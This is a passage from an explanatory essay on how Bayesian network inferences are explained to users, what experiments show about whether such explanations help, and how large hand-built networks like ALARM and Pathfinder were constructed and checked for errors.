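P(C | A and B) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

For the alarm, the left side is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, so the condition holds. It can fail when the effect requires both causes, as a fire requires both flammable material and a source of ignition. After someone sees smoke, finding flammable material can make a source of ignition more likely.

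Every step of such an account is true, but the account leaves out how large each effect is. With Henrion and Druzdzel's numbers, the paw prints lower the probability of a cold from 52% to about 27%, and the barking raises it back to 44%. The signs would be the same if the changes were a hundredth as large. When influences conflict, the signs may not even determine the direction of the net effect. The alarm makes fire more likely and the steam makes it less likely, so the signs alone can't show that fire ends up more likely overall. Silja Renooij and Linda van der Gaag later distinguished strong influences from weak ones, so that a strong influence could outweigh a weak one. That would help little in the fire example, where the evidence for fire has a factor of 16 and the evidence against it has a factor of about eight.

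Explanations that compare scenarios retain the probabilities. When QIQ explains the probability that Harry has a cold after he sneezes, it lists two main scenarios. In one, Harry has a cold and there is no cat (probability 0.47). In the other, he has no cold, but a cat causes an allergy (0.48). The remaining scenarios with a cold, such as a cold and a cat together, appear on a single line with a probability of 0.06. Listing every scenario would give the exact answer, but a large network has too many, so QIQ groups the least probable ones. Users can change the cutoff for this grouping.

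A list of the current scenarios still doesn't explain why a probability changed. Once the household knows about the alarm and the steam, only two scenarios remain, steam with a fire at 1.9% and steam without one at 98.1%. To explain why the probability of fire fell from 14.0% to 1.9%, we also need the earlier list, where a fire without steam accounted for 12.6 of the 14.0 percentage points. Finding steam ruled that scenario out. This explanation is faithful and easy to follow, but it works so well because the network has only three variables.

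### Tracing the evidence through a network

In a larger network, the program has to select which parts to mention. INSITE looks for chains of arrows between the findings and the hypothesis. It highlights the chains that agree with the overall result and shades those that conflict with it. According to Lacave and Díez, INSITE's main drawback is that computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows. BANTER, a medical teaching tool that Peter Haddawy and colleagues based on INSITE, describes only the strongest and shortest chains. It rates a chain by the smallest change in probability at any node along it.

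*A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi and Marsh, 2016) proposed explaining a prediction in stages. The explanation covers which important findings support or contradict the prediction and which intermediate variables the evidence flows through. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach for clinical decisions.

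*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) shows the first stage for a patient in the Asia network who has an abnormal X-ray but is not short of breath. The display gives an 80.7% probability that the patient does not have bronchitis, up from 55.0%. It lists normal breathing as the only significant supporting factor and shows no significant opposing factors. But with the network's standard tables, normal breathing alone would have given 84.7%, so the abnormal X-ray lowered the probability by four percentage points. The display is short partly because it omits this opposing finding.

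Other researchers present the network's reasoning as an argument. Sjoerd Timmer and colleagues (2017) extract a "support graph", a part of the network that connects all the evidence to the target variable through a series of inferences. Sevilla and colleagues object that the graph combines everything into one argument, without showing which finding or path had the most effect.

Their own method divides the reasoning into "factor arguments". The program first lists the paths from each finding to the target that visit no node twice. It estimates the effect of each path by passing updates from table to table, and measures the path's strength as a change in the logarithm of the target's odds. It then compares the result of multiplying the paths' separate effects with the result of treating the paths together. If the two are about the same, it presents the paths as separate arguments, and otherwise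 it joins them. Finally, it sorts the arguments by strength and fills in sentence templates.

Joining the paths addresses the problem of interactions. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate it with two fair coins and a third variable that is true only if both land heads. Learning that one coin landed heads triples the odds that the third variable is true, from 1:3 to 1:1. If both land heads, a separate argument for each coin would suggest odds of 3:1, or 75%, but the third variable is certainly true. The coins therefore belong in a single argument, as do the alarm and the steam, since steam alone is no evidence about fire. For explaining away, one of the templates first states what the shared effect would usually suggest and then how the other cause changes the conclusion.

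The method loses some accuracy. Sevilla and colleagues describe their measure of a single step as purely heuristic. They tested the method on seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes and compared it 200 times with a standard approximate algorithm. The two sets of probabilities ranked cases in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92, but the average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points. An error of 14 points would be as large as the whole probability of fire after the alarm rings. The arguments also tended to make the evidence look stronger than it was.

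The wording loses more detail because the templates use "strongly" for any change in log odds between 1 and 10, which with natural logarithms multiplies the odds by about 2.7 to 22,000. Computing time rises steeply, so Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 nodes with a width of 2. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025) tested similar explanations, which put separate paths into words, on non-expert users.

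### Language models and formal queries

In 2002, Lacave and Díez reported that no explanation method for Bayesian networks had tried to offer a dialogue with the user or taken account of what the user already knew. Language models make both much easier. A conventional program can compute the posteriors, likelihood ratios and active paths, and a language model can turn them into prose and answer follow-up questions.

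This arrangement doesn't change the network's calculations, but the narration can still be wrong. A reader can easily check a stated 1.9% against the network's output, but checking a sentence such as "the steam accounts for the alarm" is harder because it requires comparing several posteriors. A fluent narrator could also summarize the first balance sheet above by saying that steam is strong evidence against fire, without adding that this holds only when the alarm is ringing.

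Formal queries could help with such checks. *BayesL* (2025) introduces a language for asking whether a posterior exceeds a threshold, whether two variables are independent given a third, or what would follow if an entry in a table were different. For instance, a user could ask whether the typing error described earlier (0.05 instead of 0.50 for steam alone) would put the probability of fire above 40% when the alarm rings, and the answer would be yes. But to check a narration this way, someone would first have to translate its sentences into queries, which could introduce errors too.

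Some recent designs restrict what the language model does. In *MoBayes* (2026), a framework for conversational diagnosis, the language model turns a patient's statements into structured evidence and puts the system's questions into words. A separate Bayesian module updates the probabilities, chooses the questions, and decides when to stop or to withhold a diagnosis. People can inspect this module, but its conclusions still depend on how accurately the language model turns the patient's statements into evidence.

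*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a way to limit the damage from such misunderstandings. The network would treat the language model's reading as "virtual evidence", a likelihood ratio that shifts a variable's probability without fixing its value. Suppose the alarm is ringing and someone writes that the bathroom looks a bit misty. If the language model records steam as a fact, the probability of fire drops to 1.9%. If the network instead treats the message as four times as probable with steam as without it, the probability drops only to about 5.7%. The paper describes deriving valid ratios from a language model's own probabilities as an open problem. A faithful explanation of the 5.7% would therefore have to mention that the factor of four was an assumption.

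## Do explanations help the people who use a network?

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still not help the person who reads it. Most researchers who tested explanations asked people whether they liked them. Fewer checked whether people could answer questions about the network, and even fewer checked whether they made better decisions. An experiment from the early 1990s is still among the most informative because it recorded people's decisions before and after they saw an explanation.

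### Trainee doctors and the ALARM network

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE, the program that measures a finding's influence by leaving it out, on six anesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students. Each of the 13 worked through ten written cases, each with a short description of an operation and nine monitor readings. They wrote down possible diagnoses and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM, a 37-node network for interpreting such readings during surgery, and answered the same questions again.

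The participants saw ALARM's probabilities in every case, and in half of their cases they could also ask INSITE to explain them. Suermondt and Cooper matched the cases for difficulty and assigned them at random. An anesthesiologist who had worked on neither program judged which diagnoses were correct. Thirteen participants each worked on ten cases, for a total of 130 "subject-cases", 65 with explanations and 65 without.

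| Outcome | Subject-cases without explanations | Subject-cases with explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant added a wrong diagnosis after using the computer | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| The participant's planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| The participant rated ALARM's model as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
| The participant rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

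The result for wrong diagnoses is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test of whether explanations help. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.06. Both tests also treat the 130 subject-cases as independent, although each participant supplied ten of them.

The participants made fewer new mistakes with explanations, but they didn't find the advice more helpful. They rated it better than "somewhat helpful" in 31 subject-cases with explanations and 35 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown any benefit from INSITE.

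The ratings of ALARM's model are the only sign in this experiment that explanations made people more critical of the network. Suermondt and Cooper suggested that the explanations showed users how many possibilities ALARM left out. They called the difference between 24 and 14 statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The explanations also slightly increased the number of top ratings for the model, from 9 to 11.

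The most important limitation is the choice of cases. Suermondt and Cooper did not want the computer to mislead anyone, so they checked beforehand that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten. Participants who agreed with ALARM were therefore always right, and an explanation that simply made them trust the computer could have produced the same improvement. The experiment can't show whether INSITE would have helped them reject bad advice. Suermondt and Cooper's first open question was whether explaining a misleading conclusion would give users false confidence in it or allow them to discard it.

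### Reading an answer and working one out

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately people could answer questions about a network. They recruited English speakers in the UK through a crowdsourcing website and taught them the basics with a small network about a car battery. After 55 people dropped out, ran out of time or got fewer than half of the tutorial questions right, 124 remained. Most of them had little or no experience with Bayesian networks. Each received written explanations, visual ones with colors and animations, both kinds, or neither.

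One of the two test networks modelled Dermascare, an invented skin condition that can result from visiting Podunk Beach or using a certain sunscreen. According to the explanation, learning that someone used the sunscreen changes the probability of Dermascare in two ways. Sunscreen users are more likely to have visited the beach, which raises the probability by 32 percentage points, while the sunscreen's direct effect lowers it by 4 points. To prevent people from relying on common sense, Nyberg and colleagues made two versions of each network with the same arrows but different probability tables.

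The explanations measured each finding's contribution as if it had been entered last, so the order of entry didn't matter. When other findings changed that contribution a lot, the explanations also gave the contribution without them. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were with each type of explanation than with none.

| What the question was about | Written | Visual | Both |
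|---|---|---|---|
| The contribution of a finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| The interaction between two causes of the same effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The path by which a finding has its effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These are large improvements, but the explanations contained the answers to all three types of question. For example, one question asked how much the sunscreen finding changed the probability of Dermascare by way of the beach, and the written explanation said that the finding "greatly increases" it.

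Other questions required a further inference. Participants who had read about the effect of the beach had to say what would happen to the probability of Dermascare if they learned that someone had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. It would rise, since eating the ice cream makes a visit to the beach more likely. None of the explanations detectably improved answers to these questions. In the alarm example, a similar mistake would be to read that steam makes a fire less likely but fail to see that a fogged mirror does too. The experiment included only three such questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Nyberg and colleagues attributed the result to the limited training.

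The group without explanations was also at an unusual disadvantage. Ordinary network software lets users add a finding, watch the probabilities change and look up the tables, but the experiment's screens allowed none of this. The results therefore show that explanations are better than a static picture of a network, but not that they are better than letting people experiment with it.

Combining words and visuals helped less than Nyberg and colleagues had predicted. They reported that the combination was significantly better than one format alone in only two of eight comparisons, and their detailed table gives a p-value of 0.075 for one of those two. Across all four groups, the median score was 62% on one network and 52% on the other, although both networks had only a few yes-or-no variables.

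### Explaining away and independence

The gains in all three formats were smallest for questions about two causes of the same effect, which involve explaining away. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* left this reasoning out of its tutorial as possibly too difficult for the general public, although both of its test cases involved it.

However, most people had little trouble with explaining away in Henrion and Druzdzel's story about the sneezing guest, where the causes were familiar and people had to give only the direction of each change. The participants often compared complete stories, which Henrion and Druzdzel warned can lead to severe biases if people overlook a likely story or misjudge its relative probability.

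Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie (2014) found a similar pattern when they reviewed psychological experiments on causal networks. People's judgments usually moved in the right direction but were often not sensitive enough to the network's structure and probabilities. People also tended to treat variables as relevant when the network made them irrelevant. Someone who reasons this way about the alarm would take the neighbor's call as further evidence of fire even after hearing the alarm.

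This is not always a failure of reasoning, because the person may disagree with the model. They may suspect that the neighbor has seen smoke, which would justify an additional arrow from Fire to Call. They could be right, but an experimenter who took the diagram as the standard would count their answer as wrong. An explanation that included the sentence "the neighbor calls only because of the alarm" would at least reveal the disagreement.

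Expertise may not solve the problem in larger networks. Nyberg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pilditch and colleagues for the claim that even experts can't foresee how evidence will spread through a long sequence of probability tables, or which of several paths will be strongest.

Some people also struggle with the notation. Participants in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* took a short quiz after an illustrated introduction and a video. About 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows, but only 65% chose the expected example of a node, "Patient lives in a polluted area". Of the rest, 22 people chose a probability, 16 chose an arrow, and four chose "a doctor's diagnosis". The quiz counted the diagnosis as wrong, although it could be a variable in a network.

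### Which explanations people prefer

Several studies measured only what people thought of the explanations. Butz and colleagues showed 20 people from various professions a network about a homicide case and explained it with an argument tree, scenarios, a table and a text. Eleven people said the network itself gave the most insight, while four chose the scenarios and three chose the text. The network and the scenarios tied as the easiest to understand, with 11 votes each. Thirteen people couldn't reach a conclusion from the table, which used Kyrimi and Marsh's method.

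This is the best result for the bare diagram in any of these studies, but it may be weak evidence of how well people understood the diagram. Butz and colleagues said they measured only perceived understanding, and participants often asked what the arrows and percentages in the displays meant. The network was also designed for the scenario method, which may have favored the scenarios. The full study, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), again asked people about their perceived understanding, according to its abstract. Nyberg and colleagues nevertheless say it measured comprehension.

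Sevilla and colleagues asked 25 people from their own professional network, mostly computer scientists and engineers, to compare three kinds of explanation for the Asia network. The participants did not know which method the researchers had developed. They always saw a simple before-and-after display first, followed in varying order by factor arguments and the first stage of Kyrimi's method. After excluding four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it, Sevilla and colleagues obtained these results:

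| Explanation | Easy to follow (out of 5) | Helped understanding (out of 5) | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after display | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |
| Kyrimi's method, first stage | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |

Factor arguments clearly got the best ratings, but participants did not have to answer any questions about the network. We can't tell from the ratings whether factor arguments gave people a more accurate understanding or only a stronger feeling of understanding. The difference matters because the probabilities implied by the factor arguments were off by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the task would not have revealed these errors.

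Kyrimi's method did badly in both comparisons, although neither set out to recruit clinicians, for whom Kyrimi designed it. According to *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Kyrimi and colleagues had presented their explanations to 16 medical experts. Still, one complaint in Sevilla and colleagues' study seems justified. Some participants could not see why the method ignored part of the evidence, as it did with the abnormal X-ray in the bronchitis example.

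*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* tested factor arguments on people without specialist knowledge. The study recruited 124 people and analyzed the answers of 88, after excluding those who finished too quickly, gave poor answers or made more than one mistake on a quiz. Each person saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one.

Most participants found the unexplained prediction clear but still wanted an explanation. After reading it, most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust. But the study had no control group, and participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, so the ratings do not show how much the explanation changed their understanding. The paper acknowledges that people might answer differently if they had to rely on the predictions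 in a situation with real consequences.

Clinicians responded much less favourably to a Bayesian network in Orłowska's 2024 master's thesis, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, assessed tools that predicted whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in the hospital. They found the network hard to understand, unhelpful and too much effort. They preferred a decision tree built to explain the prediction, and liked Shapley values best. These values divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, like the averages of 5.6 for the alarm and 0.35 for the steam.

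Orłowska thought Shapley values succeeded because they simply add up. This supports Henrion and Druzdzel's concern about having to choose between what is reliable and what people can understand. The clinicians preferred the format that gives each finding one fixed number, but that format doesn't show that steam counts against a fire only if the alarm is ringing.

Preferences are some evidence of understanding. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, people who rated the interface as more usable tended to score higher on the questions, although nobody had told them their scores. The correlation was 0.41, so the ratings accounted for only about 17% of the variation in scores.

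### What people consider a good explanation

People's choices also differ from some formal definitions of a good explanation. Pacer, Williams and colleagues described a small causal system and an event to online participants (*Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, 2013). In the first experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation for the event. In the second, 165 people rated explanations that the researchers supplied. Both figures exclude the many participants who failed checks on whether they had read the material.

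Pacer and colleagues compared the answers with four formal measures: the most probable explanation, the most relevant explanation, the explanation tree and the causal explanation tree. The explanation tree adds variables one at a time and ranks the results by their posterior probability. The causal explanation tree instead scores a possible cause by how much bringing it about would raise the probability of the event being explained.

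In one of the systems, a disease depended on a genetic risk factor and a vaccination. Of the explanations people wrote for it, 73% named both the risk factor and the missing vaccination. The rank correlation between the explanations' popularity and their formal scores was 0.93 for the causal measure and 0.83 for the most relevant explanation, but only 0.32 for the most probable explanation and 0.17 for the explanation tree. The causal measure and the most relevant explanation also did best in the second experiment.

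In the first experiment, none of the measures worked well for the other system, which had the structure of an electrical circuit. The highest correlation was 0.22. Participants were almost evenly split between an explanation with one cause (40%) and one with two causes (43%), although the second was less probable and more complicated.

These results give designers a reason not to present the most probable explanation by default. But they also show that people may be satisfied with an explanation that isn't the most probable one. A program that fitted its explanations to people's preferences could make the network seem clearer while telling users less about the probabilities.

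Another approach is to ask experts to explain a network's results. *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* did this in a case study and concluded that the experts' explanations exposed limitations in existing algorithms. Expert explanations could give programs a better model to follow, but someone would still have to test whether users understood them.

### Would an explanation expose a wrong network?

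These experiments provide a fair amount of evidence on which explanations people like, some on whether people can follow them, and a little on whether decisions improve. They provide almost no evidence on whether explanations help people notice that a network is wrong.

Whether explanations help probably depends on their type. Suppose the alarm network contains the typing error from earlier (0.05 instead of 0.50 for steam alone). When the alarm rings and the bathroom is full of steam, the network gives a 16.5% probability of fire instead of 1.9%. A household that phones the fire brigade when the probability reaches 10% would call after every steamy shower that set off the alarm.

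An explanation based on plus and minus signs would be the same for both networks. In both, the alarm makes a fire more likely and the steam makes it less likely again, so the explanation would be true but would make the wrong result sound reasonable. An explanation that included the sentence "steam alone rarely sets off the alarm (p=0.05)" would give the household a chance to object. None of the experiments above compared explanations in this way.

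Orłowska's thesis comes closest to testing how people respond to bad advice. The clinicians followed the tools' predictions 86% of the time, although only half were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they also accepted every correct one. Orłowska described this as possible over-reliance. But the sample was very small, and the 86% combines all three tools, so it doesn't show whether the Bayesian network made errors easier or harder to notice.

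Stronger evidence comes from experiments with linear models. Across several experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked a total of 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the result. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

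A Bayesian network might do better, since a specialist could recognize a single false number in its tables, or worse, since it usually contains more numbers and its calculations are harder to follow. Until someone repeats the experiment with Bayesian networks, we can't assume that showing people a network will help them find its errors.

People who help to build a network may be better able to criticize it. BARD, an online system that several of the researchers behind the Podunk Beach experiment worked on, guides groups without specialist training through building a network together. Its experiments tested how well people solved reasoning problems with the system's help, which is a different task from finding a mistake in someone else's network.

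Users may be able to spot faults without specialist training, though the evidence is slight. In one explanation from *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage to a car, but the display showed the probability rising from 12.8% to 55.3%. After a short introduction, several participants noticed that the wording of the explanations did not match the displayed changes. The text described one path at a time, while the display showed the combined effect of all the evidence. This was a real fault, though in the explanation and not in the network. Other participants asked where the initial probabilities came from and why the network considered "no damage" the most likely outcome of an accident.

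## How large did hand-built networks become?

Most of the networks in these experiments had so few variables that a reader could look at every table. Networks built for practical use soon grew too large for that. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (1987) considered 30 variables a moderate size and noted a lack of larger published examples, partly because practical algorithms had only recently become available. In *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, Mahoney (1996) wrote that 109 nodes had counted as large at the start of the 1990s and that a medical network had since reached 448.

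Researchers still use many of the early networks to test new algorithms. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection that accompanies a statistics package, lists their sizes:

| Network | Purpose | Nodes | Arrows | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | Monitoring patients | 37 | 46 | 509 |
| Hailfinder | Forecasting severe weather | 56 | 66 | 2,656 |
| Pathfinder | Diagnosing lymph-node diseases | 109 | 195 | 72,079 |
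| MUNIN | Diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 |

The last column leaves out any probability that follows from the others because they must add up to 1.

The counts depend on the version. For Pathfinder, *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) gives 74,854 probabilities, 2,775 more than the repository, although both counts leave out probabilities that follow from the others. The book lists 108 features, while *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) mentions more than 130. The repository's maintainer also checked the files for errors, such as variables that depend on nonexistent nodes, and fixed them where necessary, so a downloaded copy may differ from the network the builders used.

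### Why the probabilities outgrow the nodes

The number of nodes is a poor measure of how much there is to read. MILDEW, a network in the same collection, has 35 nodes and 46 arrows, almost the same as ALARM, but needs 540,150 probabilities, over a thousand times as many. ANDES, also in the collection, has 223 nodes but needs only 1,157 probabilities.

The difference comes from how many parents each variable has and how many values they can take. A variable with r values needs

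(r − 1) × (number of values of the first parent) × (number of values of the second parent) × …

probabilities. The alarm has two yes-or-no parents and needs four. With ten such parents, it would need 1,024. If the variable and its ten parents each had four values, such as absent, mild, moderate and severe, the table would need 3,145,728.

No specialist could supply a table of that size entry by entry. The most widely used shortcut is the noisy-OR, which applies to yes-or-no variables. It assumes that each cause, when present, produces the effect with a fixed probability of its own, whatever the other causes do. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. A "leak" term covers everything that the network leaves out:

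P(no effect) = (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of one present cause) × (1 − strength of the next) × …

Ten causes then need ten strengths and a leak, which makes 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

The alarm's table almost follows this rule. A leak of 0.01, a strength of 0.949 for fire and a strength of 0.495 for steam reproduce three of its four entries. For fire and steam together, the rule gives 0.975 instead of the table's 0.98. This difference leaves the probability of fire after the alarm rings at 14.0%. With only two causes, the rule needs three numbers instead of four.

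It saves far more in large medical networks. *Probabilistic diagnosis using a reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR knowledge base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) described QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for internal medicine. QMR-DT connects about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings with some 40,000 arrows, an average of ten per finding. CPCS, the network with 448 nodes, also came from an existing medical knowledge base. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 1994) used the noisy-MAX, a generalization of the noisy-OR, because many CPCS variables have more than two values.

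| Network | Nodes | Probabilities with full tables | Probabilities with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPCS | 448 | 133,931,430 | 8,254 |
| QMR-DT | about 4,600 | at least 4 million | about 45,000 |

The probability counts for CPCS come from lecture slides by Daphne Koller, which attribute them to Pradhan's paper. The counts for QMR-DT come from adding up its diseases, arrows and findings, assuming that each disease has one prior probability, each arrow one strength and each finding one leak probability.

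*Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* describes these shortcuts as a way to simplify acquiring the knowledge for a network. They also make part of the checking easier, because a doctor can consider how often one disease would produce one finding without imagining a patient with seven diseases at once.

But someone who checks a noisy-OR also has to decide whether its rule fits. It doesn't fit a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, because neither can start a fire alone. It also can't represent a flat battery that makes an alarm less likely to sound, because adding a cause to a noisy-OR never makes the effect less likely. A full table would at least have an entry for each combination of causes, which a specialist could dispute. The leak is also hard to check because it stands for causes that nobody has named. In the alarm network, the leak of 0.01 would include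 burnt toast.

QMR-DT's numbers are a further step away from expert judgment. In *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, Shwe and colleagues derived the probabilities from QMR's disease profiles and national hospital-discharge statistics. QMR had used its own scores for how often a finding occurs with a disease, so anyone who doubts a strength in QMR-DT has to check both the original score and its conversion to a probability.

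### How Pathfinder's builders got their numbers

Heckerman describes in detail how he built Pathfinder with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, who supplied the medical knowledge. The earlier probabilistic versions treated all microscopic features as independent given the disease, which they knew was wrong. In 1986 they tried to draw the missing dependencies directly, but failed because the field was too broad and Nathwani was uncomfortable judging some of the dependencies.

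Heckerman's solution was the similarity network. Nathwani first drew a graph that joined diseases he or another pathologist might confuse. For each joined pair, he then drew a small network containing only the features that help tell the two diseases apart. One pair of Hodgkin's subtypes needed just four features, all types of abnormal cell. A program merged the small networks into a single large one.

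A second technique reduced the number of probabilities Nathwani had to supply. For each feature, he grouped together the diseases in which it would be equally likely. One unusual change in the lymph node needed only five groups, so he had to give five sets of probabilities instead of one for each of the 63 diseases. Across the network, these "partitions" cut the number of probabilities from 74,854 to 13,736.

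The work took 82 hours. Heckerman and Nathwani needed 8 hours to define the diseases and features, 3 to join similar diseases, 32 to draw the small networks and 39 to fill in the probabilities. The partitions took about 4 of those 39 hours, which left Nathwani an average of about nine seconds for each probability. The total does not include testing, and Heckerman says Nathwani spent four months building and evaluating the network.

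It also does not seem to cover all the work on the definitions. Heckerman and colleagues asked four specialists to agree on what the features meant. One had been using "rare" to mean one to five Sternberg–Reed cells (large cells typical of Hodgkin's disease) in a section of four square centimeters, while another used it to mean one to ten. The specialists usually came to agree on one meaning, and when they did not, Nathwani chose.

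### Easier to write or easier to check?

Similarity networks made Pathfinder easier to write. Going through pairs of diseases helped Nathwani notice several features he had forgotten in the previous version. Each network was also small enough to check.

Heckerman's proof that merging preserved the expert's judgments assumed that no combination of values had a probability of zero, but many of Pathfinder's probabilities were zero. Nathwani therefore spent more than eight hours inspecting the whole merged network and considering whether he accepted many of the independences it implied, a process he described as "quite painful". Heckerman concluded that an expert who finds it difficult to compose a network for a whole field should not be expected to validate it once it is built.

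Partitions more plausibly made checking easier. When Nathwani assessed a probability twice, his answers seldom agreed to more than one significant figure. Without partitions, he had assessed the probabilities for the amount of dead tissue separately for many diseases, and his answers differed slightly even where he saw no medical reason for a difference. Anyone checking those tables would have found distinctions that he hadn't intended. With partitions, he grouped the diseases by how aggressive they are and gave one answer for each group. In an informal comparison of about ten features, he strongly preferred the new probabilities, although he could tell which ones were new.

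Some other shortcuts made the network harder to read. Six of Pathfinder's features each give the percentage of cells of a certain type, and these percentages have to be consistent with a total of 100%. The features therefore depend on one another, and a faithful diagram would join all of them with arrows. Heckerman left these arrows out and added a node, TOTAL 100%, as a common effect of the six features. This node has a single value that is always treated as observed, and its table rules out combinations that are inconsistent with the total.

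This approximation is clever, but readers have to remember the common-effect rule. A reader who saw no arrows between the six cell types and overlooked TOTAL 100% would wrongly conclude that the cell types were independent given the disease.

Builders can also assemble a network from fragments. Mahoney's team was developing a collection of linked networks, each covering one aspect of a military situation. Mahoney proposed an object-oriented format that would record what the variables and values meant along with the probabilities, which should help readers as well as builders.

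The more similar the fragments are, the fewer probabilities a reader has to check. Suppose a building has thirty apartments, each with the same fire alarm. One fragment with six probabilities could be reused for every apartment, so a reader would check six numbers instead of 180. But a typing error in that fragment would affect all thirty apartments. The reader would also have to check the connections between fragments, such as whether a fire in one apartment makes a fire next door more likely.

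### How long would it take to read one?

A person reading one probability per minute would need eight and a half hours to read ALARM and 44 hours to read Hailfinder. Pathfinder would take about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, although its builders wrote it in 82 hours. MILDEW would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

One minute per number is an assumption. At ten seconds per number, close to Nathwani's own pace, a reader would need 200 hours for Pathfinder. But Nathwani was stating his own beliefs, one feature at a time across groups of diseases. Comparing a probability with published cases would often take much longer than a minute.

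The time needed to check a network also depends on its format. A reader with Nathwani's partitions could check his 13,736 judgments in 229 hours at one minute each, plus time to check the groups. The repository's count of 72,079 is close to the total without partitions. A reader with tables of that size would have to read the same judgment many times or work out which entries were copies.

Readers could save time by checking a random sample. If 1% of Pathfinder's probabilities were wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one wrong entry about 95% of the time, and reading it would take only five hours. Sampling is a good way to tell whether a network has many mistakes. But if only one entry were wrong, the sample would have about a 0.4% chance of including it, and one wrong entry can be serious.

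Readers also need to know where the numbers came from, which can be hard to find out. In 2000 Ann Nicholson already had copies of Hailfinder but had to ask a mailing list for the publication that first presented it. Edwards (2000), in *Information about Hailfinder*, recommended his own 1998 article as the nearest thing to a report on the work. He advised against a 1996 paper by Abramson, Brown, Murphy and Winkler because it was "well-supplied with errors", but he did not list the errors or say whether any affected the network itself.

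### How did the builders find mistakes?

Pathfinder's builders mostly looked for mistakes by running cases. They tried the final version on about 70 imagined patients, and Nathwani judged the resulting lists of diseases. When he was dissatisfied with a list, the source of the problem was usually easy to find and correct.

An advantage of explicit tables is that when a case produces an odd result, the builders can trace it to particular numbers and change them. But this method finds only the mistakes that some case exposes. Seventy cases are little more than one for each of the 63 diseases, and the 108 features allow more than 10⁵¹ possible patterns of evidence.

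Nathwani was also judging a network that he had filled in himself. His dissatisfaction could show that his individual probabilities did not fit his overall judgment of a case, but the test would not detect a mistake about a disease that he had made in both. The builders of QMR-DT also relied on cases. Middleton, Shwe and colleagues devoted the second part of their report, *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, to its diagnostic performance.

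Pathfinder's builders also found its most serious known error by running cases. In preliminary evaluations, an early version got more than 10% of cases wrong because Nathwani had too readily assigned zero probability to findings that were unlikely but possible. A single zero can rule out the correct disease regardless of the other evidence. If someone entered zero for the probability that a fire alone sets off the alarm, a ringing alarm and a dry bathroom would put the probability of fire at zero, and even a call from the neighbor could not raise it.

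A program can list all the zero probabilities in a network in seconds, but deciding which are justified is difficult because a justified zero looks the same as a careless one. The final version of Pathfinder still contained many zeros, in part because pathologists define some diseases by findings that must be present.

To correct the early version, Nathwani assessed all its probabilities again. He had originally gone through the features one disease at a time, but he found that he much preferred to compare the diseases one feature at a time. The resulting version needed 16,620 probabilities, which took him 35 to 40 hours. This is the closest Heckerman's account comes to someone going through an entire Pathfinder model number by number, and Nathwani was replacing the old numbers, not checking them. Heckerman says the final version was tested mostly on imagined cases.

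Heckerman and colleagues also did a limited sensitivity analysis of Pathfinder, which tested the effect of patients' preferences but not of the probabilities. The program represented these preferences as numbers for how bad each wrong diagnosis would be for a patient. Changing the preference numbers could change the recommended diagnosis considerably, but it had little effect on which feature the program suggested examining next. They therefore let Pathfinder suggest observations but not recommend a diagnosis.

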